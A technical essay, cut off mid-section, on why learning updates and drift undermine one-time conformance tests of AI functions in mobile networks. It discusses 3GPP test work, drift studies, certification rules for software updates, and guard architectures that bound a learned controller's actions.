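# Continuous conformance verification for AI-driven networks after learning updates

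## How network equipment is tested and where AI enters

Continuous conformance verification means repeatedly checking telecommunications equipment against its specification for as long as the equipment is in use. Equipment is normally checked only once. For example, a manufacturer submits a new phone to a laboratory before sale, the laboratory runs an agreed set of tests, and network operators treat the result as lasting. But the result holds only while the equipment behaves as it did in the laboratory, and later training can change the behaviour of equipment that contains artificial intelligence (AI).

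A conformance test is a reproducible test of whether equipment meets a specification's requirements. A conformance claim is a statement that a particular system meets a particular specification under stated conditions. The claim is based on the tests, so it helps to know who writes them and what they cover.

### From specification to certificate

Mobile networks follow specifications from 3GPP, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, which unites seven standards organisations from China, Europe, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. Genoud (2026), in *Testing the conformance of mobile devices implemented based on the 3GPP standards*, counts more than 850 participating companies and 16 active working groups. One of these groups, RAN5, specifies the conformance tests for phones and other user devices, while the other fifteen specify the system itself. RAN stands for radio access network,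 the base stations and their radio links to phones. RAN4 sets most of the radio performance requirements that RAN5 turns into tests.

The split between the two groups is deliberate. *How the work gets done*, on the explainer site School of Specs, points out that a limit on transmitter power fits in one sentence. Proving that a phone stays within the limit requires a defined signal, a measurement bandwidth, a tolerance, a temperature and a pass criterion. If the limit and its test were in the same document, every clarification of the test would also alter the requirement.

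RAN5 normally begins work once the core specification is complete and companies show interest in testing it. Its members go through the specification for sentences containing "shall" or "should", turn these into test purposes, group the purposes into test cases and describe each case in prose. For signalling tests, a task force of 22 experts then translates the prose into TTCN-3, a programming language for testing. Before the code becomes official, RAN5 has it run on a system simulator, a machine that imitates a 3GPP network, with a real phone connected. According to Genoud, the task force maintains about 7,000 such test cases. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) hosts the task force, and ETSI's *3GPP Testing* states that only the task force's code counts for the industry's certification programmes.

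Regulators require type approval before a phone can be sold, which mainly covers health and safety, electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility and the use of frequencies. Industry certification is usually voluntary and covers function and interoperability. The Global Certification Forum, which certified 674 devices from 106 manufacturers in 2025, and PTCRB run it for 3GPP devices. Operators may add acceptance tests tuned to their network settings and may refuse to sell a phone that has not passed them. For everything else, an operator relies on earlier tests that others ran on a sample of the product.

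### Messages, performance and the whole network

"Conformance" can refer to quite different properties, and a pass on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The exchange of messages is the easiest property to test. A protocol test checks whether a device sends the right message, in the right form, at the right point in a procedure. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry body that specifies open interfaces inside the radio access network, has extended this type of test to machine learning. In its architecture, a controller runs applications called rApps, which communicate with the controller's services over the R1 interface. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026) lists version 5.00 of the R1 test specification, with test cases for model training, deployment and discovery alongside older topics such as fault management. An rApp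 that passes can correctly follow the procedures for having a model trained and deployed, but passing does not show whether the trained model makes good decisions.

Minimum performance is harder to test, because the tester has to choose the conditions. RAN5's radio tests measure, for example, how cleanly a phone transmits and how well it receives, under specified signal levels and a specified mathematical model of the radio channel. RAN4 has applied this approach to AI. 3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025), which 21 organisations submitted to record the group's agreements, states that the goal of testing is to verify that an AI function reaches a minimum performance. By default, the channel model and the signal-to-noise ratio stay fixed throughout a test. Existing requirements on how a phone measures and manages its radio links still apply while AI is in operation.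 The text also warns test designers to avoid tests that a phone can pass while performing poorly in the field. Engineers can often work out from a conventional algorithm's design how it will behave between the tested conditions. This is much harder with a trained model, so the choice of conditions matters more.

A conformance test, as Genoud defines it, covers a single product connected to a test system. It does not measure effects on the wider network, such as dropped calls in a neighbouring cell or a district's electricity consumption. Operators learn about those from field trials and their own measurements. This gap matters little for a phone but a good deal for software that adjusts hundreds of base stations at once.

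### The AI functions that raise the problem

The current 5G standard, Release 19, applies AI to three features of the radio link between phone and base station: beam management, prediction of channel state information, and positioning. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the general description of the 5G radio system, lists all three, and 3GPP's *Topic summary for [116][131] NR_AIML_air_part1* (2026) shows that RAN4 is working on requirements and test frameworks for them.

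*Beam prediction* is the AI part of beam management. At high frequencies, a base station concentrates its signal into narrow beams, and the phone conventionally measures many of them to find the best one. A model can instead estimate the best beam from measurements of a few, and it can run in the phone or the base station. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (Huang, Wen and Li, 2025) describes a common measure of the model's quality, which is how often its top *K* predictions include one of the beams that turned out best.

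*Channel prediction* concerns channel state information, or CSI: the phone's report on how the radio path alters the signal, which the base station uses to direct its transmissions. These reports typically arrive every 40 to 160 milliseconds, and for a moving phone they go stale in between. A model in the phone (in principle also in the base station) predicts the state of the channel a few milliseconds ahead. Huang and colleagues give the usual measure of accuracy, squared generalised cosine similarity:

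SGCS = |w̃ᴴw|² / (‖w̃‖² ‖w‖²)

Here w is the vector of antenna weights for the true channel, w̃ is the vector obtained from the prediction, and ᴴ denotes the conjugate transpose. The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A conformance test for this function measures something closer to what the user receives. A 3GPP record of RAN4's meeting in February 2026 lists tests with two families of standard channel models, TDL-A and TDL-C, and a value of γ = 2.2. In 3GPP's older tests of channel reports, γ is the data rate when the base station transmits as the phone's report recommends, divided by the data rate when it picks its antenna weights at random. If γ has the same meaning here, a phone passes when its predictions make the link at least 2.2 times as fast as random weights would. This criterion is clear and repeatable, but the result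 applies only to the model in the phone at the time of the test, on those channels.

*Channel compression* shortens the report. An encoder in the phone turns the channel information into a short string of bits, and a decoder in the base station reconstructs it. The encoder and decoder are called a two-sided model because they must work together, but they usually come from different companies. In June 2025, 3GPP approved standardisation work on this function for Release 20. A laboratory needs a decoder to test the phone's encoder, and the 3GPP text of 2025 lists four possible sources: the phone's maker, the base station's maker, a complete specification in the standard, or the test equipment's maker working from a partial specification. A decoder from the phone's maker will suit the phone's encoder, but base stations in use may contain a different decoder, so a pass may not show that the phone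 works well with them. Huang and colleagues report that RAN4 is developing a test suite with a standard test decoder.

*Positioning* uses a model to estimate a phone's location from radio measurements, which is useful where reflections from walls cause errors in geometric methods. The model can run on the phone or in the network, and engineers judge it by the distribution of its position errors.

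*Controllers that tune base stations* run only in the network. They change settings such as transmission power, antenna direction or equipment sleep times, usually across many cells. O-RAN ALLIANCE documents list energy saving and cell shaping as use cases. In a field trial with the Japanese operator KDDI, Samsung used AI to tune cells individually on a live network. Samsung says it has tested and trained the system in the field since 2024.

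### Training, inference and change

An AI model is an algorithm trained on data to recognise patterns or make decisions without further human intervention, according to *The AI/ML landscape for smart networks and services* (2025), a white paper from SNS JU, the European Union's research partnership on networks. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. Inference means using the trained model to turn inputs into outputs, such as turning a few beam measurements into a prediction of the best beam.

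Developers also use "testing" to mean measuring a model on data held back from training. The 3GPP text of 2025 defines model testing this way, as part of training, and adds a note that the term does not apply to conformance testing. A developer may therefore have thoroughly tested an updated model that has not undergone any conformance test.

In offline training, developers train the model away from the running function, typically in a data centre, and then install the result. In online training, the function keeps learning from live data while in use. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model and keeps its structure. The Korea Testing Laboratory proposed a similar definition in a contribution recorded in a 3GPP summary from April 2025, and distinguished fine-tuning from a "model update". Model replacement installs a different model, perhaps with a different structure. All of these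 are learning updates, meaning changes to a deployed system's behaviour that come from training.

Drift is a different kind of change, in which the model stays the same but its surroundings no longer match the conditions it was trained in. New buildings, a new antenna, or changes in user habits can cause it. Drift is a frequent reason for learning updates, and Huang and colleagues cite 3GPP studies in which a shift in the input data degraded channel feedback performance.

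3GPP mostly manages these models indirectly. Its signalling often refers to a functionality, an AI-based feature that the network can switch on or off regardless of the model behind it. For example, a phone can report to a base station that it offers beam prediction without identifying the model it uses. This leaves the network with much less to track and lets manufacturers keep their designs private. It also means that a model can change while the network still refers to it by the same name. Lifecycle management is the set of procedures for training, activating, monitoring, switching, updating and deactivating AI functions.

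RAN4's reference test arrangements for the phone and base-station functions in 5G assume offline training for both one-sided and two-sided models. A manufacturer can still retrain a model offline and send the new weights to phones already in use. Huang and colleagues describe partial updates of only a few kilobytes.

Learning in operation is more prominent in the plans for 6G. One candidate function corrects the distortion that a phone's power amplifier adds to its signal, either in the phone before transmission or in the base station after reception. Companies differ over how to train it. For the base-station case, 3GPP's *WF on [117][107] 6G AI* (2025) lists offline training for Ericsson and ZTE, online training or fine-tuning for Samsung, and offline training for OPPO, which left online training for further study. 3GPP's *WF on [118][107] 6G AI* (2026), a draft from the following meeting,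 lists both online and offline training for both locations. 3GPP's *Moderator summary #0 on AI/ML for 6GR* (2025) reports that RAN1, the group responsible for the physical layer of the radio link, has agreed to encourage companies to state the type of training they assume for each 6G proposal. Online learning in phones has so far only been proposed. It is more likely to appear first in network controllers, because their operators have the data and computing power at hand.

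### The three-way table of November 2025

RAN4 had been discussing since October 2024 how to test models that arrive after a phone is sold. In a 3GPP text from that period, "Option 1" was to test a new or updated model for conformance before deploying it to phones in use. "Option 2" was to test whether performance monitoring works and whether the system recovers when performance drops. In November 2025 the group agreed on a table that listed the possibilities in chronological order. 3GPP's *Topic Summary for [118][107] 6G AI* (2026) reproduces the table, which reads as follows in the terms used here.

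| Way to assure performance | When | Where | RAN4's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance test before sale | Before the phone ships | Conformance-testing laboratory | Same as existing conformance testing |
| Pre-activation test | After the phone ships, before a new AI functionality is switched on | For further study: phone maker's laboratory or a testing laboratory | Similar to product testing |
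| Post-activation monitoring | After the new functionality is switched on | For further study: live network in the field | None |

RAN4 agreed on the table to align companies' understanding, and it left both kinds of post-sale check for further study. The table is provisional and imposes no duty on anyone. An earlier draft from the same meeting, in the 3GPP document of 2025, placed post-activation checks in the live network, but the agreed version leaves the location open. The agreed version also calls these checks only "similar to" Option 2. That qualification is justified because testing in a laboratory whether a monitoring mechanism works differs from using that mechanism to judge a function in the field.

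The wording covers only phones, not base stations or network controllers, even though learning during operation is closest to practical use in controllers. It also refers to a "new" functionality. It is unclear whether a fine-tuned model counts as new when the phone already offers the functionality it supports, which is the most common case in continuous verification.

The conformance tests for Release 19's AI functions are recent work. RAN5's draft 3GPP agenda for November 2025 lists AI testability under general discussion papers, and in April 2026 Genoud still listed writing Release 19 test cases among the group's next tasks. For 6G, 3GPP has set the principle that designers must make features testable in both phones and base stations. RAN4 has scheduled work to settle its AI framework, including lifecycle management, from the second quarter of 2026 to the second quarter of 2027. 3GPP plans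 to freeze the detailed protocols of Release 21, the first release with 6G specifications, in December 2028.

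## How a learning update makes a test result and a specification out of date

### A claim in four parts

Every certificate rests on the claim that a model M, in operating conditions C and working with equipment E, meets a specification S. For a phone that predicts its radio channel, M is the set of weights in the phone on the day of the test, C is the standard channel models at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, E is the test system that stands in for a base station, and S is a particular version of the 3GPP requirements. The laboratory tests only this combination, but operators rely on the result for phones in other places, connected to other base stations. This works as long as the differences are small. A change in M, C or E can make the claim false even though the certificate has not changed.

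A learning update changes M. In Nokia's *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI-native cellular systems*, three of the company's standards specialists expect manufacturers to update AI functions much more often than conventional algorithms, because AI functions depend on their training data. They point out that devices that passed with an earlier model will already be in the field when an update arrives. *AgentRAN* (2025) describes an experiment in which an update needed no operator. A language model supervised an application that managed interference between cells. The application had learned from a phone moving along one route, and its predictions failed when the phone took another. The language model detected the errors, retrained the application on data from both routes, checked that accuracy had improved and deployed the new version. Accuracy reached 95% on both routes.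 The update improved the application, but any test of the earlier version would have described software that was no longer running.

Conditions can change while the model stays the same. In *RANPilot*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) added one cell to a live 5G testbed without changing the existing models. An anomaly detector then classified only 30 to 50% of cases correctly, because it mistook ordinary interference from the new cell for malicious activity. Versions adapted in advance reached 89 to 97%. A second model, which predicted throughput for video streaming, had errors above 10 megabits per second on the roughly 8% of traffic that least resembled its training data. Operators add cells routinely, and nobody would normally retest a phone or a controller in a laboratory because of it.

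The equipment at the other end matters most for two-sided models. If a base station's maker retrains its decoder, the encoder in the phone is still the one the laboratory tested, but the pair may perform differently. One-sided models can also depend on equipment in ways that are hard to see. *Supervised Device Charting with CSI Measurements from Commercial 5G NR User Equipments* (2026) reports on a model that learned to distinguish five commercial phones by their channel measurements. Its error rate was 0.55% on data from the same day and 12.94% on data from the next day. On the second day, the phones were in different positions, the laboratory had changed slightly and one radio unit had different wiring. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the wiring from that of the room.

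S differs from the other three because a new version of a specification does not make an old claim false, since the claim refers to the old version. But the old version can stop being a useful description of good equipment, so the test result and the specification can each go out of date separately. A test result is out of date when the model has changed since the test, and repeating the test fixes this. A specification is out of date when its reference models, test data, baselines or metrics no longer represent how people use the equipment. Repeating the test does not fix an outdated specification, because a new pass against it would still be uninformative.

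### How much evidence survives an update

Some arithmetic shows how quickly a result can lose its value. Suppose a laboratory runs 300,000 independent trials of an AI function and sees no failures. (Real performance tests usually allow some failures, but zero keeps the sums short.) If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when

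*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / 300,000 ≈ 3 / 300,000 = 1 / 100,000

The laboratory can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000 for inputs like those in the test.

Now the manufacturer retrains the model. Let *d* be the share of inputs on which the old and new models give different outputs. Whenever the new model fails, there are two possibilities. Either the old model gives the same output, and so fails too, or the two models differ. It follows that

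new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + *d*

If the models differ on 2% of inputs, the guaranteed bound becomes 0.00001 + 0.02, or about 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times weaker than before. This is the worst case. The new model may well be better on every input where the two differ, but the 300,000 old trials contain no evidence about that. To keep the bound at 2 in 100,000 by this argument alone, the models could differ on no more than 1 input in 100,000, and few manufacturers would consider so small an update worth shipping.

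*Multi-Generator Continual Learning for Robust Delay Prediction in 6G* (2025) deals with a model that predicts delays in the radio network and needs retraining as new types of phone and new network settings appear. Training on the new data can erase what the model learned from the old data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The model then fails on inputs that it used to handle correctly, which are the inputs the old test result gave assurance about.

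Replacing the lost evidence takes fewer trials than the bound suggests, because the old trials still cover the 98% of inputs on which the models agree. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) presents a system for testing successive versions of a model that uses this fact, so people label only the inputs on which the old and new versions differ. In the example, a laboratory could draw 6,000 of the disputed inputs at random and test the new model on those. If it saw no failures, the failure rate among disputed inputs would be below about 1 in 2,000. Because disputed inputs make up 2% of the total, they would add at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate. The combined bound would be 2 in 100,000, with 90% confidence that both bounds hold, after one fiftieth of the original number of trials. Finding the disputed inputs still means running both models on about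 300,000 inputs, but their outputs can be compared without knowing the right answers.

AI functions in networks do not always meet the conditions for this calculation. It works best for models that choose from a list, such as a list of beams. A channel compressor produces strings of bits or vectors of numbers, and after fine-tuning nearly all of these may differ slightly, which puts *d* close to 100%. The tester then has to decide how large a difference counts. The calculation also assumes that both models receive the same inputs. A controller that adjusts transmission power changes the network and therefore the measurements it receives next, so the new model will soon face situations that the old one never produced. The laboratory also needs access to both versions, which manufacturers may not want to give. The bound covers only a single update, but losses can build up over a long series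 of updates.

### Which parts of a specification go stale

When a model learns, the parts of a specification that go out of date are those that someone had to choose to make testing an AI function possible. Many other requirements are unaffected. For example, a limit on transmitter power means the same thing whatever software is in the phone.

Test data are the clearest case. For AI functions, 3GPP's 2025 text takes synthetic channels as the starting point and lists data from field measurements only as a candidate. Synthetic channels differ from those at real sites. *Sim2Field* (2025) compared versions of an AI channel estimator over the air in an indoor laboratory. The version trained on standard 3GPP channels lost 18% of data blocks, while a version trained on a simulation of that room lost 16% and achieved about 16% higher throughput. Even tests on recordings of real signals can overstate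 a model's accuracy. In *Improving 5G AI-RAN MCS Selection by Predicting Retransmissions* (2026), a model trained on real 5G measurements was 8.9 percentage points less accurate in live operation than on recorded data. Such gaps already exist when the specification is published, and they can widen as operators add frequency bands and antennas and as manufacturers train on field data that resemble the test channels less and less.

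Baselines go out of date less noticeably. 3GPP intends to use the performance of conventional methods as the baseline where AI improves an existing function. A requirement to do at least as well as the method of 2025 is demanding in 2025, but it is of little use once every phone on the market easily exceeds it. Metrics can have a similar problem. For beam prediction, the 3GPP text lists several candidates besides the top-*K* measure, including how often the model's top choice is the strongest beam. Suppose an update makes a phone propose four beams for the base station to try instead of one. A test that scores only the top choice would still give a clear result, but it would no longer reflect the performance the user gets.

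Reference models are the hardest part. For channel compression, RAN4 studied whether the standard could specify one fixed test decoder and still test every manufacturer's encoder consistently. Companies simulated a dense urban network with base stations 200 metres apart and most users indoors. The encoder compressed 832 numbers describing the channel into a 64-bit report. The score was again squared generalised cosine similarity, this time between the true channel eigenvector (the direction in which the link is strongest) and the decoder's reconstruction of it, with 1 for a perfect match.

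In one track of the study, companies trained decoders on their own simulated data. RAN4 selected three of these, with low, medium and high average scores, and froze them. Each company then trained an encoder to work with the frozen decoders. The encoders worked, but scores varied by as much as 30 to 50% depending on whose data the companies used for training and testing, even though all the companies had generated their data from the same written assumptions.

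In the other track, RAN4 pooled data from MediaTek, Ericsson, Vivo, OPPO and Nokia. When companies trained an encoder and decoder together on the pooled data and tested them on it, scores stayed within about 2% of each other's average. The group then froze a decoder trained on the pooled data and changed what the encoders learned from and what the testers used:

| Data for training the encoder | Data for the test | Variation around the average score | Without the outlier |
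|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Pooled | −2% to +1.4% | – |
| Company's own | Pooled | About ±4% | ±1.5% |
| Company's own | Company's own | −40% to +13% | −8% to +5% |

Only the test data changed between the last two rows, so the data account for most of the extra spread. Some companies' simulated channels may be harder to compress than others, or may suit the frozen decoder badly. A score therefore depends on the dataset as well as the phone, and a frozen decoder can serve as a common reference only if the standard also freezes the test data. RAN4 similarly concluded that letting test equipment makers build their own decoders can work if the standard fully specifies the decoder's structure and everyone uses the same dataset.

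The study also showed a drawback of freezing both. When companies tried simpler encoder designs with a frozen decoder from Samsung, many found that the simplest type lost performance, although two other types generally worked. Training the decoder with several kinds of encoder at once reduced the loss for most companies. A manufacturer that later moves to a new encoder design could therefore score badly because of the reference decoder, even if the design works well with the decoders in use by then. Nokia's specialists also warn that a mismatch with the test decoder might cause even a good encoder to fail.

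The study behind the 30 to 50% figure compared companies at one point in time and did not follow any model through an update. Its data were all simulated, and one outlier accounts for most of the widest range in the table. RAN4 deliberately ignored the absolute scores, so no encoder passed or failed. In a related trial, where companies built their own decoders from a frozen encoder, some found variation of less than 5% even when the phone's encoder was trained and tested on a company's own data. The results show that conformance scores for two-sided models depend heavily on data, but they do not show how quickly a frozen decoder goes out of date. *Neural CSI Compression Fine-Tuning* (2025) comes somewhat closer, since it moved a trained compressor into simulated environments that differed substantially from its training data. Performance fell severely until the researchers fine-tuned the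 model.

### NICT's three assumptions

The *AI-Native Networks White Paper*, published in May 2026 by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), argues more broadly that conventional verification depends on three assumptions, and that all three fail when AI helps control a network.

The first assumption is that a tester can separate the thing under test from everything around it. NICT describes a telecommunications operator whose AI shifts capacity to an edge node, a small data centre near the users, to handle a surge in traffic. At the same moment, a cloud company's AI moves computing work to the same node in response to an electricity shortage. Neither system takes account of the other, and the node becomes overloaded. Testing either system separately might find nothing wrong.

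Testing also relies on fixed conditions. A test is reproducible if the same conditions lead to the same result. NICT argues that a learning system's output also depends on its internal state and on everything it has learned so far, so two runs with the same external inputs may produce different results.

The third assumption is that engineers can trace a result to its cause. In the edge-node example, they would have to compare decision logs from two companies that record events in different formats and at different levels of detail. By the time they finish, one of the models may have changed again. They need the cause to know which part of the conformance claim failed and what to test again.

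NICT concludes that agreed specifications may no longer be valid after the next update, and that verification has to confirm conformance continuously. This is sound for the reference models and test data discussed above, but too sweeping for requirements about outcomes. If a specification requires a controller to keep dropped calls below a certain rate, retraining the controller may cause a violation, but the requirement remains valid.

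The white paper's summary says that the assumptions "no longer hold", while its third chapter at one point calls them "difficult to maintain". The softer wording fits today's equipment better. NICT observes that many current systems, such as the analytics function in 5G core networks and O-RAN's controllers, still mainly analyse, predict and play a supplementary role in optimisation. A lab can still test a phone with an offline-trained model by itself in a chamber, and the phone should give the same result tomorrow if its weights and inputs are the same. The white paper's examples of interacting controllers are constructed scenarios, without measurements of how often such interactions occur. The difficulty they describe will grow as operators let more learning systems act on the same network.

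### Drift in operating networks

Measurements from real networks give a better idea of how fast the conditions in a claim change. The best-known early study is *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021), whose revised version uses data from a major US mobile operator, collected between January 2018 and March 2022 from up to 898 4G base stations in one metropolitan area. The researchers trained models to forecast six measures of network performance 180 days ahead, then tracked the errors of models they never retrained. Drift appeared in every type of model and for every size of training set they tried. Forecasts of data volume suddenly became less accurate in April 2020, when pandemic lockdowns began, and recovered later that year. Their errors rose again gradually from March 2021 and peaked around January 2022.

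Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy, regular retraining on the latest two weeks of data. The weekly schedule required 169 updates. Compared with leaving the model unchanged, it cut the average error by 40% for data volume and 55% for the peak number of users, but raised it by 48% for the rate of dropped calls. For gaps in voice calls, weekly retraining made almost no difference, and retraining every 180 days raised the error by 76%. Dropped calls and voice gaps both change in bursts, and recent data can be a poor guide to what follows.

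A newer study from Ericsson, *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN* (Armstrong, 2026), used production data from four operators' networks, with between 537 and 12,861 cells each. The detector it studied sorts cells into categories by their usual performance figures and flags any cell that strays too far from its category. Armstrong fixed the categories using data from one week in November 2025 and ran the detector on the following weeks without retraining. To measure detection, Armstrong replaced some of the real data with data from cells in another category and counted how many of these artificial faults the detector found.

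In the worst network, the share of faults detected fell from 73.8% after one week to 52.7% after four, with most of the loss in the last two weeks. Two other networks declined by four to six percentage points over the same period. The fourth hardly changed, though its detector found fewer than half the faults to begin with. Armstrong also checked the log of cells that the operator had locked (taken out of service) and found no entry for the worst network that coincided with the drop. A rule that required a new test only after such a recorded configuration change would have missed the problem. The detector weakened because real traffic changed, although the faults used to test it were artificial.

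Not all models decline at this speed. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) tested a classifier that recognises types of encrypted internet traffic, using recordings from an internet provider's backbone network. Its score, an average over traffic types that penalises both missed and false identifications, fell by 10 points in three weeks on one dataset. On another, it did not fall noticeably over the same period and was still 75% after nearly a year. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) used the first of these datasets with a different classifier and found a slight improvement over time, from 0.768 to 0.791. The paper does not call this resistance to drift, because only six days of later data were available for testing. The apparent rate of decline depends on the dataset, the choice of traffic types and the length of the test, which matters to anyone setting an expiry date for certificates.

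*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) reports a similar result over a longer period for a mobile operator's model that predicts which customers will leave. The frozen model met its targets for up to five months, but its precision dropped sharply within that time, and the usual statistics on changes in the input data did not explain the drop.

These studies cover forecasting, fault detection, traffic classification and customer behaviour, for which operators have long records. They show that conditions in operating networks change enough within weeks or months to harm some models badly, though others are almost unaffected. None of the studies followed a phone function that passed a 3GPP conformance test and later failed it. How far their findings apply to beam or channel prediction is still a matter of judgement. Radio propagation follows fixed physics, but buildings, antennas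 and the mix of phones change.

### What an update leaves intact

Learning cannot invalidate the test result of a model that nobody retrains, because the weights are still those the laboratory tested and the same test should still produce the same outcome. Such a model can become unsuitable through drift or through new equipment at the other end of the link. In that case, the first remedy to consider is a better test or a restriction on where the function may operate.

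Some evidence also remains valid after retraining. New weights for beam prediction do not affect a phone's electrical safety. If conventional code composes a device's messages, the protocol tests of that code remain valid. An rApp that correctly requests training over the R1 interface will normally still do so after the training. Tests of a guard, a conventional component that blocks any model output beyond a fixed limit, also remain valid. A manufacturer that can show which requirements depend on the model has much less to test after each update.

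The case is least certain for controllers that keep learning in live networks, although NICT worries about them most. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of controllers that learn by trial and error, finds only limited evidence on how they perform when they keep adapting after deployment. The O-RAN studies it covers do not compare scheduled retraining with retraining in response to drift, and none demonstrates the whole sequence from detecting drift to validating the new controller.

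## The case for one test with fixed limits on behaviour

Many AI functions in networks use a model with frozen weights, so learning cannot invalidate their test results. If the manufacturer later changes the weights, certification bodies can use the procedures they already have for changed software, since phones have received updates for years. A manufacturer can also rely on a guard that blocks outputs beyond fixed limits, whichever version of the model produces them. If these points hold, it is reasonable to doubt that networks need continuous verification.

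### Software updates under today's certification rules

GSMA (2020), the mobile operators' trade association, recalls that manufacturers once could not send security updates to phones remotely. They can now send fixes and new features regularly.

Since it began, the Global Certification Forum (GCF) has required manufacturers that modify a certified phone to show that it still complies. Its founding document, the GSM Association's *VCS Principles* (1999), sets this rule but does not require them to repeat the laboratory tests. For any requirement, manufacturers can use evidence from the specified test, another test that gives the same confidence, the results of related tests, or an analysis of the phone's design. They keep this evidence in a compliance folder, and an outside auditor reviews a sample of folders each year.

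A Global Certification Forum (GCF) certificate has no expiry date, according to CAICT, a Chinese telecommunications research institute. GCF issues new criteria every three months, and each version expires, but the expiry only limits which version a manufacturer can choose for a new certification. GCF's *IoT End Product Certification Guide* (2025) explains that members download the current criteria from a private portal, so the present rules may differ in detail from those of 1999. Under the guide, a company that builds a certified radio module into a product such as an electricity meter can rely on the module's test results instead of repeating the tests.

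PTCRB, the other certification scheme for 3GPP devices, publishes its procedures. PTCRB's *Program Management Document* (2025) requires further certification, under an "engineering change order", when a manufacturer changes the version of a phone's radio or protocol software or recompiles it. Changes to apps or the operating system do not require this if the radio software is a separate module that stays the same. The laboratory decides how much to retest, using "objective and defensible criteria". It can decide that no tests are necessary, but must justify this in writing for each type of test. If one update goes to 30 phone models and requires only a check of the version number, the laboratory checks six of them and the manufacturer checks all 30.

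Software sent over the air must either match certified software bit for bit or be certified itself. A manufacturer can use a change order to add a frequency band that software alone can enable, but enabling 5G on a 4G phone counts as creating a new platform and requires a full initial certification.

Schemes for other products also give manufacturers a larger role after the first test. The NFC Forum, which certifies short-range contactless technology, offers a faster certification route after an operating-system update. The manufacturer describes the changes, lists the affected test cases and signs an attestation about the hardware (NFC Forum, 2025). The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter FastTrack Recertification FAQ* describes a scheme for smart-home products in which an authorised laboratory tests the first version and trained member companies can test many later updates themselves.

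US radio law comes closest to fixed limits. The federal rule in eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment* requires no filing for software changes that leave a transmitter's emissions unaffected. For a software-defined radio, the manufacturer must submit new test results, and wait for the regulator to acknowledge that the change is acceptable, before loading software that takes the frequency range, type of modulation or maximum power outside the approved values. Within those values, the software can change freely unless it worsens unwanted emissions outside the intended channel. A badly retrained model for correcting a power amplifier could do this, so the manufacturer would have to measure emissions again even if frequency and power stayed the same.

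### Where the comparison with ordinary software breaks down

In certification practice, a certificate can stay valid after a software update without a full retest, because engineers can usually tell what the update affects. They can compare two versions of conventional code, see that a change concerns emergency calls, and rerun the tests for emergency calls. Comparing two sets of model weights reveals little about the situations in which the model will now behave differently. A laboratory would therefore have trouble finding objective criteria for a partial retest, and would probably have to test the whole AI function again.

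It is also unclear whether PTCRB's rules treat weights as radio software, because a phone can load a few kilobytes of new weights without recompiling any code. However, PTCRB's list of changes that require certification is not exhaustive, and a manufacturer violates the rules if it knowingly makes a change that affects network performance without recertifying the phone. A retrained model could easily fall under that provision.

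If weights do count as radio software, PTCRB would require a new version number each time they change, and the number has only two digits. With 00 and 99 reserved, a phone that received a new model every week would run out of numbers in less than two years. Phones that learn individually would have a worse problem with the rule on bit-for-bit matching, because each would soon contain weights that no laboratory had tested. The existing rules can therefore accommodate occasional manufacturer updates much more easily than learning in the phone.

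### The CATT and Qualcomm proposal

The Chinese company CATT and the American chipmaker Qualcomm have made a similar case in RAN4, where the agreement of November 2025 had left post-sale checks for further study. 3GPP's *Topic Summary for [118][107] 6G AI* (2026), which a Samsung moderator prepared for the February meeting, records that both companies saw no need for a pre-activation test. They proposed that a new functionality should undergo the conformance test before sale, and that performance monitoring would be enough when a model's parameters are fine-tuned, retuned or reloaded. Huawei also saw no need for a pre-activation test unless significant interoperability problems emerged. The summary records no agreement on these proposals.

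Under the proposal, a manufacturer could correct a weak model without waiting for a laboratory, so phones would spend less time running the weak version. The division also fits 3GPP's practice of managing functionalities instead of individual models.

The line between a new functionality and fine-tuning is harder to defend as a measure of risk. It classifies updates by what the manufacturer did to the model, but the operator cares about how much the phone's behaviour changed. Reloading parameters could replace every weight in a model while keeping its structure. In the earlier example, an update that changed 2% of a model's outputs weakened the guarantee from old tests by a factor of 2,000, and the effect would have been the same if the update had been classified as fine-tuning. The proposal would also be more lenient than PTCRB's treatment of ordinary software, because a retrained model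 could go into use without any laboratory looking at it, whereas a laboratory must at least consider retesting when a manufacturer recompiles protocol code.

CATT and Qualcomm rely on monitoring, in addition to a test before sale, to catch updates that make a phone perform worse. Their position therefore depends on how well the monitoring works.

### How a guard works

A guard gives a better reason not to retest a model, because its protection does not depend on how the model was trained. A well-known design is the Simplex architecture. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, include it in a research agenda for vehicles, drones and other machines that use AI. The design combines a learned controller, which should perform better, with a monitor and a simpler controller that engineers have verified. For each decision,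 it works as follows:

1. The learned controller reads the latest measurements and proposes an action.
2. A simple checker compares the action, or its predicted effect, with fixed limits.
3. If the action respects the limits, the system carries it out.
4. If not, the conventional controller takes over until conditions are safe again.

In a similar design, called shielding, a shield replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one and leaves the learned controller in charge of the next decision. In both designs, engineers prove that the limits hold whatever action the model outputs. The proof covers the checker, the permitted alternatives and the switch between controllers. It doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it remains valid after retraining as long as the update doesn't change any of those three components.

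Congestion control is a good example because the limits are easy to write down. A computer sending data over the internet has to decide how much data, called the window, to have in transit before the receiver acknowledges it. A window that is too small leaves the link partly idle, while one that is too large fills queues along the route and delays all the traffic passing through them. Conventional algorithms adjust the window by fixed rules. A learned controller uses a neural network that reacts to recent measurements such as delays and losses.

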